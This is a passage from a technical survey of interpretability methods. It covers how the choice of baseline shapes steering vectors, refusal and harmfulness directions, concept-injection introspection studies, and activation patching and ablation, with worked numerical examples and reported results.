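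Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They used reinforcement learning to train a vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first token. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. A vector can therefore be useful even if it does little more than make one word more likely.

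Avoiding the label confound doesn't guarantee a useful vector either. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a number puzzle whose solutions are arithmetic expressions, so no single word marks success. By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. Yet none of the directions they tried, including the mean difference, consistently improved the model's reasoning.

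### Separating harm from refusal

Vectors for refusal have a similar confound. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compute one in the standard way, by subtracting the average activation over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones. The two sets of requests differ in topic, in whether the model judges them harmful and in whether it refuses them. Cheng and colleagues used the logit lens to read what the vector contributes through attention heads and found words for both harm and refusal.

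Models sometimes refuse harmless requests and accept harmful ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore sorted requests into four groups, by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it, and compared the groups' activations at two tokens. At the last token of the request, the activations clustered by harmfulness, whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers, they clustered by refusal.

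But the model may have misjudged the exceptions, so the later activations could still represent its assessment of harm. The online write-up of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises this objection itself. Zhao and colleagues therefore reversed the meaning of the reply. They described a request, such as making a cake, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" if it could cause harm and "No", a word typical of refusal, if it could not.

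Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In an example with a harmful request in Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". Pushing the model towards refusal therefore made it call a harmful request harmless, which is what we would expect if the direction mainly encouraged words of refusal.

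The two directions have a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but they come from different tokens, which could make them less alike. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared refusal with a related property, moral approval or disapproval, at the same token. The cosines were 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5, all within the range expected by chance at that token. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction may still partly encode topic, because harmful and harmless requests are usually about different things.

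## Choosing the baseline for a steering vector

Harmless requests are an obvious baseline for harmful ones, even if the two differ in topic, but many concepts have no such counterpart. For example, someone who wants a model to write more about fishing must decide what to subtract from the average activation over texts about fishing. The usual choices are an opposite class, neutral text and the average of many other concepts, and they give different vectors.

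### Opposites, neutral text and the grand mean

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, illustrate the choice with the sentence "This film is wonderful". A researcher can subtract the activation for "This film is awful" or the one for "This film lasts two hours". Let o be the effect of giving any opinion, and let f be the effect of a favourable one, with −f for an unfavourable one. Then

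wonderful − awful = (o + f) − (o − f) = 2f
wonderful − two hours = (o + f) − 0 = o + f.

Subtracting an opposite-class baseline removes the effect of having an opinion, while subtracting a neutral sentence leaves it in the vector. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues built both kinds of vector for sentiment, political stance and depression in five models. They scaled the vectors to equal length, added them to activations and measured the result with a classifier trained to tell the two poles apart. The opposite-class vector moved the classifier's standardised score by 0.294 on average, and the neutral-baseline vector by 0.055. Part of this gap comes from the test itself, because a classifier trained on the two poles will respond more strongly to a vector made from them. But the gap still suggests that much of a neutral-baseline vector has little to do with which pole the text expresses.

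Fishing has no opposite, so the opposite-class method doesn't apply. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues developed the idea in ojorgensen's post into a method for such cases. They subtract the mean activation over general training text, a broader baseline than Tuomi's average over prose sentences. In one test, they averaged GPT-J's activations over worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and used the average to make the model perform the task without examples. At layer 15, centring raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, and centring did not help at every layer.

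They also steered GPT-2 Small away from toxic comments. The centred average of many loving texts gave more positive and less toxic continuations than "Love" minus "Hate". These two vectors differ in the number of examples as well as the baseline, so the better evidence for centring is that the same loving texts worked less well without centring.

A *grand mean* is the average of the class means for a whole set of concepts. With m classes, subtracting it from the target's mean gives

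μ_t − μ_G = ((m − 1)/m) · (μ_t − average of the other classes' means).

So the direction is the same as for the target minus everything else in the set. With two classes, such as truthful and untruthful sentences, the result is half the vector you get by subtracting the opposite class. With many classes, the subtraction removes whatever they have in common, which depends on the classes chosen.

### Differences hidden in a benchmark

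*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the main test for vectors of this kind, and is built from short descriptions of concepts. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 replies that include the concept, and the model that the researcher wants to steer writes 72 without it. A language model then rates the steered replies from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

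The two sets of replies differ in more than the concept. The instructions for the positive examples come from a single genre (text, code or maths), while those for the negative examples come from all three. The authors of the replies differ too. In the additive picture, the difference-in-means is therefore

μ_t − μ_0 = t + g + w,

where t is the concept, g is the genre and w is the effect of GPT-4o-mini's writing. All concepts share the same negative examples, so w appears in every vector. A grand mean should remove nearly all of it, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the examples for the other concepts. With 50 concepts and one negative class, only 1/51 of w would remain. The genre cancels less completely, because it varies from concept to concept.

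Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested what happens when a nuisance is specific to the target. They took ten AxBench concepts and sorted the instructions into five topics by their activations. For each concept they built one data set with the natural mix of topics and another of equal size in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic.

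The grand-mean vector scored 0.565 with the natural mix of topics. With the skewed mix it scored 0.306, and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so the topic accounted for 72% of its squared length. Subtracting the grand mean could not correct this, because the other concepts did not have the same surplus of that topic. Ordinary data sets probably have milder versions of this problem. Hiramatsu and colleagues found that replies steered with difference-in-means vectors ranged over many unrelated topics.

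### Filtering the difference

Xenos and colleagues propose contrastive covariance steering, which filters the grand-mean difference through a small set of directions. (It is unrelated to contrast-consistent search.) The procedure is:

1. Subtract the grand mean μ_G from every activation.
2. For each class c, compute the scatter matrix S_c, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its examples.
3. Subtract the average scatter of the m − 1 other classes, multiplied by a weight r: A_t = S_t − (r/(m − 1)) Σ S_c.
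4. Find the k perpendicular unit directions w₁, …, w_k that maximise Σ wⱼᵀA_t wⱼ.
5. Keep only the part of the difference that lies along them: v = WWᵀ(μ_t − μ_G), where W has these directions as its columns.

For any direction w, wᵀS_c w is the average squared distance of class c from the grand mean along w. The objective is therefore high along directions where the target is far from the grand mean and the other classes are close to it. The solution to step 4 is the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues, so the method needs no training.

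A two-dimensional example shows why this can remove a topic without topic labels. Let there be two topics, at +4 and −4 on the first axis. Examples of the target concept sit at 2 on the second axis, and all other examples sit at 0. If 90% of the target's examples have the first topic, their mean is (3.2, 2), which has a cosine of 0.85 with the topic axis. (I ignore the slight shift of the grand mean.) The target's *scatter* along the topic axis is still 16, the same as for a balanced class, because +4 and −4 are equally far from the centre. The skew changes the mean but not the scatter, so subtracting the other classes' scatter cancels the topic's:

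A_t = [16 − 16r, 6.4; 6.4, 4].

The 6.4 off the diagonal is there because the concept and the topic occur together in the target's examples. Keeping one direction gives:

| Weight r | Cosine of the vector with the topic axis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.09 |

At r = 0 the filter follows the target's largest variation, which is the topic. At r = 1 the topic's own entry is zero, but its overlap with the concept still pulls the direction towards the topic. A larger r removes nearly all of the topic, which is harmless here only because the other classes do not vary along the concept axis. If they did, a large r would remove the concept as well.

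In the actual experiment, Xenos and colleagues also tried an oracle, which used the topic labels to delete the topic direction from the grand-mean vector:

| Vector | Natural topics | Skewed topics | Cosine with topic under skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand mean | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle | – | 0.583 | 0 |

The filter recovered 86% of the gap between the grand mean and the oracle. This is strong evidence that it can remove a topic, but the test favours the method because examples of the other concepts also vary in topic. The filter would keep a nuisance that appeared in every target example and in no others, because the data would not distinguish it from the concept. Centring within clusters, which Laurito and colleagues tried for truth probes, does not solve this problem either.

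The filter therefore depends on the comparison concepts. On 20 AxBench concepts, adding 5 to 10 comparison concepts gave most of the improvement over using only the shared negative examples. The score was 0.811 with 10, peaked at 0.814 with 20 and fell with 50. Xenos and colleagues suggest that a large pool may bring in noise or concepts related to the target. The penalty would also apply to any signal that a related concept shares with the target.

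On the full set of 50 concepts, the filter improved ordinary difference-in-means vectors by 0.28–0.36 points and grand-mean vectors by 0.17–0.19. The smaller gain for the grand mean makes sense if the grand mean has already removed some of the nuisance, such as GPT-4o-mini's style. For Gemma 2 9B, the scores were:

| Method | AxBench score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.48 |
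| Best other steering method | 0.53 |
| Contrastive covariance steering, k = 32 and r = 1 throughout | 0.70 |
| Contrastive covariance steering, tuned for each concept | 0.84 |
| Prompting | 1.03 |

Prompting the model to incorporate the concept still worked best. Prompting also scored highest in Llama 3.1 8B (0.97 against 0.78) and Qwen3-8B, and it had already beaten every other method that Wu and colleagues compared. But contrastive covariance steering did better than prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models.

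Its lead over other steering methods depends on how much quality loss a user accepts. With no minimum set for fluency and relevance, it improved the AxBench score by 404% over no steering, while the next best method improved it by 198%. At the strictest usable minimum, the improvements were 91% and 87%, but only 11 of the 50 concepts remained in the comparison.

The name also doesn't fit some of the chosen settings well. In 5 of the 21 combinations of emotion and model, tuning selected r = 0, which removes the penalty on other classes. The filter then keeps the directions where the target's own scatter is largest, so any benefit in those cases must come from something other than the contrast.

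### Subtracting, projecting and whitening

The remedies so far combine two operations that are easy to confuse, and other methods add a third:

| Operation | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a mean μ | x − μ | Shifts every vector by the same amount |
| Project out a unit direction u | x − u(u·x) | Sets the coordinate along u to zero |
| Whiten by the covariance Σ | Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ) | Gives every direction a variance of 1 |

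Subtracting the same mean from two activations leaves the difference between them unchanged. Projection deletes part of that difference, and whitening changes its proportions.

Setting a coordinate to zero is also arbitrary, because ordinary activations lie far from the origin. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) therefore measures the coordinate from its mean on neutral inputs, so removing a concept moves an activation to the neutral level instead of to zero.

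Projection removes signal whenever the concept and the nuisance overlap. Let the concept direction be c = (1, 0) and the nuisance direction u = (0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine is 0.6. Projecting u out of c gives

c − 0.6u = (0.64, −0.48),

which has length 0.8. The projection has deleted 36% of the concept's squared length, and the remainder has a cosine of only 0.8 with the original concept.

Suppose the measured difference is c + b·u, where b is the amount of nuisance. Projection gives (0.64, −0.48) whatever b is. If b = 1, the measured difference has a cosine of 0.89 with the concept, which is a closer match than the projected vector. The projected vector is closer only when b is above about 2.1. Subtracting a baseline that contains the nuisance at the same strength, but not the concept, would remove b·u and leave c intact. Projection is useful when no such baseline exists and the nuisance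 is large, as in the topic-skew experiment.

Real concepts overlap. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the 20 leading directions for sentiment, depression and political leaning in their five models. Deleting either the sentiment or the depression directions would leave 67–78% of the squared length of the other set, averaged over layers. Deleting the political directions would leave 82–97% of either set. Some of the overlap between sentiment and depression is presumably signal, since expressions of depression are usually negative.

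In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used both subtraction and projection to find emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters with 171 different emotions, using the same 100 topics for each emotion. They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. Because the topics were the same for every emotion, this subtraction should cancel them, along with the features of stories in general. It also cancels whatever the 171 emotions have in common, so none of the vectors can represent simply being emotional.

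Sofroniew and colleagues still found influences unrelated to emotion, so they recorded activations on neutral transcripts, found the principal components that explained half of the variance, and projected these out of the emotion vectors. This also removed any information about emotion along those components. The projection reduced fluctuations from token to token, but the main findings held without it. They expect some confounds from the stories to remain.

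Whitening can reduce the loss from projection. *LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which makes a property undetectable to any linear classifier while changing the activations as little as possible. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, exactly when all the classes have the same mean. LEACE whitens the activations, projects out the directions that correlate with the property and reverses the whitening. For a nuisance with two classes, whose means differ by δ, the result simplifies to

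x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Ordinary projection around the mean has the same form without the two Σ⁻¹ terms. Both methods subtract a multiple of δ, but in LEACE the multiple also depends on how the activations vary. If the concept and the nuisance vary independently in the two-dimensional example, Σ⁻¹u is perpendicular to c, so LEACE leaves the concept at its full length of 1, while ordinary projection shortens it to 0.8.

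This advantage shrinks when the concept and the nuisance occur together, as in the topic-skewed data. The difference between the topic means then contains some of the concept, which LEACE must also remove because a classifier could otherwise use the concept to guess the topic. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses SPLINCE, a variant that erases the nuisance while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label.

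Whitening also needs a good estimate of Σ. With 72 examples and thousands of coordinates, the estimate has no ordinary inverse, and whitening can turn small errors in low-variance directions into large ones. Contrastive covariance steering subtracts one scatter matrix from another and needs no inverse, although it too becomes unreliable with very few examples.

### The comparison words in introspection studies

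The choice of baseline also matters, though less obviously, in research on introspection, meaning a model's ability to report on its own internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed an injected "thought". At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

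Studies use different baselines for these vectors. For text, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) uses the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracts the mean over 50 unrelated words. For images, it subtracts the mean over all the concept images. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses a different prompt and a baseline of 99 words. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses a baseline of 50 words when the concepts are concrete nouns, but for a second set of concepts it subtracts the mean over 20 sentences about a contrasting concept.

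Let h_c be the activation for a word and μ_B the mean over a set B of comparison words. Replacing B with another set B′ changes the concept vector by

(h_c − μ_B′) − (h_c − μ_B) = μ_B − μ_B′.

This change is the same for every concept. If the comparison words are all concrete objects, like "Jackets" and "Gondolas" in *Detecting the Disturbance*, the vector for "justice" also encodes being abstract rather than concrete, and the vector for "trumpets" loses most of what trumpets share with other objects.

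The injections can be strong enough for this to matter. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* scales its vectors to as much as four times the length of a typical activation. Suppose the part of a vector that comes from the comparison words is half as long as the part specific to the concept, and at right angles to it. At four times the typical length, the comparison words would contribute a vector 1.8 times as long as a typical activation.

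*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a reason to expect that the choice of comparison words affects results. It tested 500 concept vectors in Gemma 3 27B and compared the concepts the model often detected with those it usually missed. The difference between the two groups' mean vectors had a cosine of 0.97 with the main axis of variation among the vectors. Replacing the detected concepts' values along this difference direction with those of missed concepts reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. The opposite swap raised detection of the missed concepts from 8.8% to 34.2%. A new set of comparison words would shift all the vectors by the same amount, so if it moved them along this direction, detection rates could change even though the concepts stayed the same.

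Detection can't depend entirely on the comparison set, though. The same study injected the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, which cancels their common baseline. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both A − B and B − A, which is hard to explain as recognition of one particular concept.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) similarly found that large open-source models could detect an injection even when they could not reliably identify the injected concept, and that their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Detection rates alone are therefore weak evidence that a model has recognised the intended concept. A direct test of the baseline's influence would keep the concept words and injection strength fixed, draw several sets of comparison words, and measure separately for each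 set how often the model detects the injection and how often it names the concept correctly.

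## Patching factual recall: how the corrupted run is made

In the introspection studies, the baseline is an average over comparison words. In activation patching, it is a second run of the model, which researchers usually make by corrupting the prompt. Researchers often use patching to find where a model recalls a fact. For example, many models continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and patching can show which activations carry the information that links the tower to the city.

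### Three runs and two subtractions

The experiment has three steps:

1. In the clean run, give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, give it "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome".
3. In the patched run, give it the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets beginners patch an activation by dragging it from one prompt to the other. In its example, moving the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

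To measure partial effects, let M be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect is then the same ratio as R in the bar-chart study:

E = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted).

If M is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, then E = 3.5/7 = 0.5.

Replacing h_corrupted with h_clean is the same as adding the difference vector h_clean − h_corrupted, so anything the two activations share cancels. E then compares the outputs before and after the replacement, which removes whatever the corrupted run's output already contained. M is also a difference, so an effect that raises "Paris" and "Rome" equally cancels too.

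The denominator is the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a small gap makes minor changes look large. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used prompts like "The number of a's in apple is" to study how models count letters. They kept only pairs in which M was positive in the clean run and at least 0.5 higher than in the corrupted run.

Recovery values above 1 can indicate a programming error. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports effects at or above full recovery in every layer of one model, StableLM-2 1.6B. The cause was code that inserted nearly finished information at every layer. But recovery can also exceed 1 legitimately, contrary to the paper's rule. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that some attention heads work against the right answer. Restoring the helpful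 components without those heads can overshoot. The better warning sign of the error was that the effect hardly varied between layers.

### Noise or another landmark

Kevin Meng and colleagues, who popularized this kind of experiment in 2022, added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors the model starts from) instead of using a second landmark. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. They found that restoring clean activations helped most in the early-middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject, and proposed that the model recalls the fact there.

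In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much this depends on the noise. They made 145 pairs of factual prompts whose subjects have the same number of tokens, so that one subject could replace the other. In GPT-2 XL, they restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with a swapped subject. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap.

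On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the swap gave a sharper picture than noise. Part of the peak also came from restoring several layers at once. With noise as the corruption and the probability of the right answer as the measure, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers therefore interact, and the peak describes the whole window rather than any one layer in it.

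Zhang and Nanda made the same comparison on a task with a known answer key. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". Earlier researchers had mapped its circuit for this task, meaning a small set of components that together produce the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then patched one attention head at a time over 500 prompts. A head counted as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the measure, they found:

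| Heads in the known circuit | Token swap | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers, which copy the answer to the output | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads, which notice the repeated name | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads, which turn the name movers away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers, which work against the answer | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

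Noise and a swap both missed most of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead revealed all three with almost every technique. The choice of which tokens to corrupt can therefore matter as much as the choice between noise and a swap.

### Why noise does more than remove information

On clean prompts, the name mover heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they attend to the other name in the same way. Noise disrupts this pattern by splitting their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

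The damage from noise also persists after patching. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, which largely control the name movers, the normalised effect was 1.04 with a swap but only 0.49 with noise. One duplicate-token head seemed to harm performance in the noisy runs, although it helps on clean prompts. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, probably because it reads the noisy embeddings directly. The head's negative effect is a subtraction artifact, because it reflects behaviour in a run that ordinary text would never produce. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in a small model.

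Noise can also remove too little. Li and Janson (2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*) found that adding noise lowered GPT-2 XL's average probability for the correct fact from 30.6% to 12.3%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noise slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used can leave the model able to answer correctly.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the token swap where it is possible, because both prompts are then ordinary text. The main practical obstacle is that token positions must match across the two prompts, and many natural corruptions shift them. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from damaged prompts, but limits its patching experiments to replaced words and misspellings, because dropping words or adding distracting ones changes the number of tokens.

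### How the output measure moves the result

The same patches can point to different tokens when the researcher changes the measure. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With probability as the metric, the last token clearly matters most. With noise as the corruption and the logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens matter more, which goes against the idea that recall happens mainly at the last token.

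Measuring effects by probability can also hide heads that lower the original answer's probability, because it can't fall below zero. In the task with John and Mary, the swap leaves that answer with an average probability of 0.03, so a patch can lower the average by at most 0.03. A head needed an effect below −0.027 to be detected, and one of the negative name movers was missed because its effect was −0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither negative head was detectable by probability, though both were still detectable by logit difference.

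Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also mislead. The corrupted run strongly prefers "Rome", so a patch that breaks the model can raise M by making "Rome" less likely. In the example with M = 4 in the clean run and M = −3 in the corrupted run, a patch that left the model with no preference between the two answers would give M = 0 and a normalised effect of 3/7, or 0.43. Looking at the two logits separately shows whether the patch raised the logit of the correct answer or only lowered that of "Rome".

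### How swapping the landmark hides "a city is wanted"

A token swap removes a nuisance by keeping it the same in both prompts, and it removes part of the signal in the same way. Consider a toy model with two parts. The lookup part adds 2 to the logits of the landmark's city and country. The category part adds 3 to every city if the prompt asks for a city, and 3 to every country if it asks for a country. The logits are:

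| Prompt | Paris | Rome | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The first prompt is the clean one, the second is the corrupted one, and the measure is "Paris" minus "Rome". The measure is 2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Patching the lookup part restores the measure to 2, so the effect of that part is 1. The category part has the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing and its effect is exactly 0.

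But the category part is necessary, because without it the clean prompt would give "Paris" and "France" the same logit. Deleting it from the clean run would still leave the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" at 2, because it raises both cities' logits equally. The category part cancels both when the activations are subtracted and when the logits are subtracted, so correcting only one of these subtractions would not reveal it.

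Changing the question instead of the landmark swaps the effects of the two parts. If the third prompt is the corrupted one and the measure is "Paris" minus "France", the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is −3. Patching the category part now has an effect of 1 and patching the lookup part has an effect of 0, although the clean prompt and the model are the same.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing corrupted prompts with this in mind. Replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" reveals components that distinguish the two people but misses those that recognise political leaders in general. Researchers may want to exclude these general components. Zhang and Nanda argue that a head that boosts every name does not belong to the circuit for choosing between two names, and they prefer the logit difference partly because it cancels the effect of such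 heads. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) practically defines the task by its corrupted prompt. Its multiple-choice experiments use two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content.

### Zero, the mean, another prompt or the best constant

Many studies skip the corrupted run and overwrite an activation in the clean run with some standard value. This is ablation, and the choice of value is again a choice of baseline:

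| Replacement | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component contributes | The model may never produce such an activation |
| Mean over a set of prompts | What distinguishes this prompt from the average | The average may lie between the activations that really occur |
| Activation from a random other prompt | What is specific to this prompt | It brings in information about the other prompt |
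| Activation from a matched prompt | The intended difference only | It hides whatever the two prompts share |

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a widely used search method. The paper recommends using activations from real prompts, because zeros and means can take the model too far from its normal states.

Li and Janson divide the harm from any replacement into *deletion*, the loss of the information the component carried, and *spoofing*, the insertion of other information. Spoofing may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or leave it with contradictory signals. Only deletion shows how important the component was, because spoofing comes from the information that the replacement adds.

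Their remedy, *optimal ablation*, replaces the activation with one constant for all prompts, chosen to do the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs a.

The loss measures how far the altered model's predictions move from the original ones. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can give a lower loss than the best constant. Random replacement can't either, because inserting a random value unrelated to the prompt gives an average of the losses from many constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest loss in it. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes constants trained in a similar way among its baselines.

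On the task with John and Mary, the harm from optimal ablation was usually a small part of the harm from the other methods:

| Compared with | Zero | Mean | Random prompt | Matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from optimal ablation, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% |

So for a typical component, about 89% of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from the choice of zero as the baseline. The baseline also affects how the components rank. The ranking from matched prompts had a correlation of only 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation, compared with 0.907 for optimal ablation.

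Li and Janson also repeated the factual-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. In windows centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Recovery was therefore more concentrated in a few layers with the constant. Li and Janson trained the constant to make the restored runs as accurate as possible, which favours high peaks but would not explain the lower recovery in other layers.

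Optimal ablation still has the problem of cancelled signal. If every prompt in the data set asks for a city, the category part of the toy model has the same activation each time. The best constant is that activation, so replacing the component with it changes nothing. Mean ablation misses the component for the same reason, but zero ablation would reveal it if the measure compared cities with countries. A researcher who wants to know whether the component is needed at all, and not just whether it carries information that varies within the task, may therefore have to use a broader data set or the cruder zero baseline.

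### Patching in the other direction

Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this *noising*, even when the corruption is a token swap. They use *denoising* for the more usual method of copying clean activations into the corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

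The answers can be opposite. Suppose that two components, A and B, feed into an output that is either 1 (correct) or 0:

| Arrangement | Neither clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | Both clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Denoising starts from the first column of results and restores one component at a time, which identifies both A and B in the OR arrangement but neither in the AND arrangement. Noising starts from the last column and corrupts one component at a time, which identifies both in the AND arrangement but neither in the OR arrangement.

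These are the four cells of the crossed design. The interaction is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. Patching in either direction measures a component's effect at only one level of the other component. Tuomi's hot-dog experiment came close to an AND arrangement, because the prediction changed only after the activation moved along both edibility and petness.

Denoising one component can also restore the answer even when other components are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron reads both words. Copying the neuron's clean activation into a corrupted run restores the answer, because that activation already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. Noising would show that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary.

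Zhang and Nanda compared noise and swaps only when patching from clean to corrupted, the usual direction, so their results do not show how the two would differ in the reverse direction.

### When other components take over

OR arrangements occur in real models, sometimes only after an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer can make another compensate. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the second layer made up for about 70% of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect for single heads on ordinary text. If nothing compensates, removing a head should lower the correct token's logit by the head's direct contribution to it. For many heads in later layers, the logit fell by less than that, although the repair was imperfect.

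Self-repair can make an important component look almost irrelevant. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 Small's circuit. The margin between the two names changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals combined.

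A backup head may have no effect while the main heads work, so removing it alone from the intact model can't distinguish it from a useless head. Gong and colleagues therefore remove each head twice, once from the intact model and once from a model that has already lost the name movers, and subtract the size of the first effect from the size of the second. The result is like the interaction in a crossed design. Ranking heads by this difference identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score that used only the intact model.

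The result depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues started by removing other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. The method needs a known set of main heads, so it can complete a circuit but not discover one from scratch.

### Cancellation in the fast approximation

Patching every component separately takes too long in a large model. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each patch needs its own run. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradient. For corrupted activations copied into the clean run, the estimate for a component is

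(h_corrupted − h_clean) · g,

where g is the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation in the clean run.

This is a linear approximation, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways it misses important components. One occurs when an attention weight is close to its maximum. The gradient is then almost zero, even if the corrupted activation would change the weight a lot. Recalculating the attention weights exactly, and approximating only the rest of the model, fixes this.

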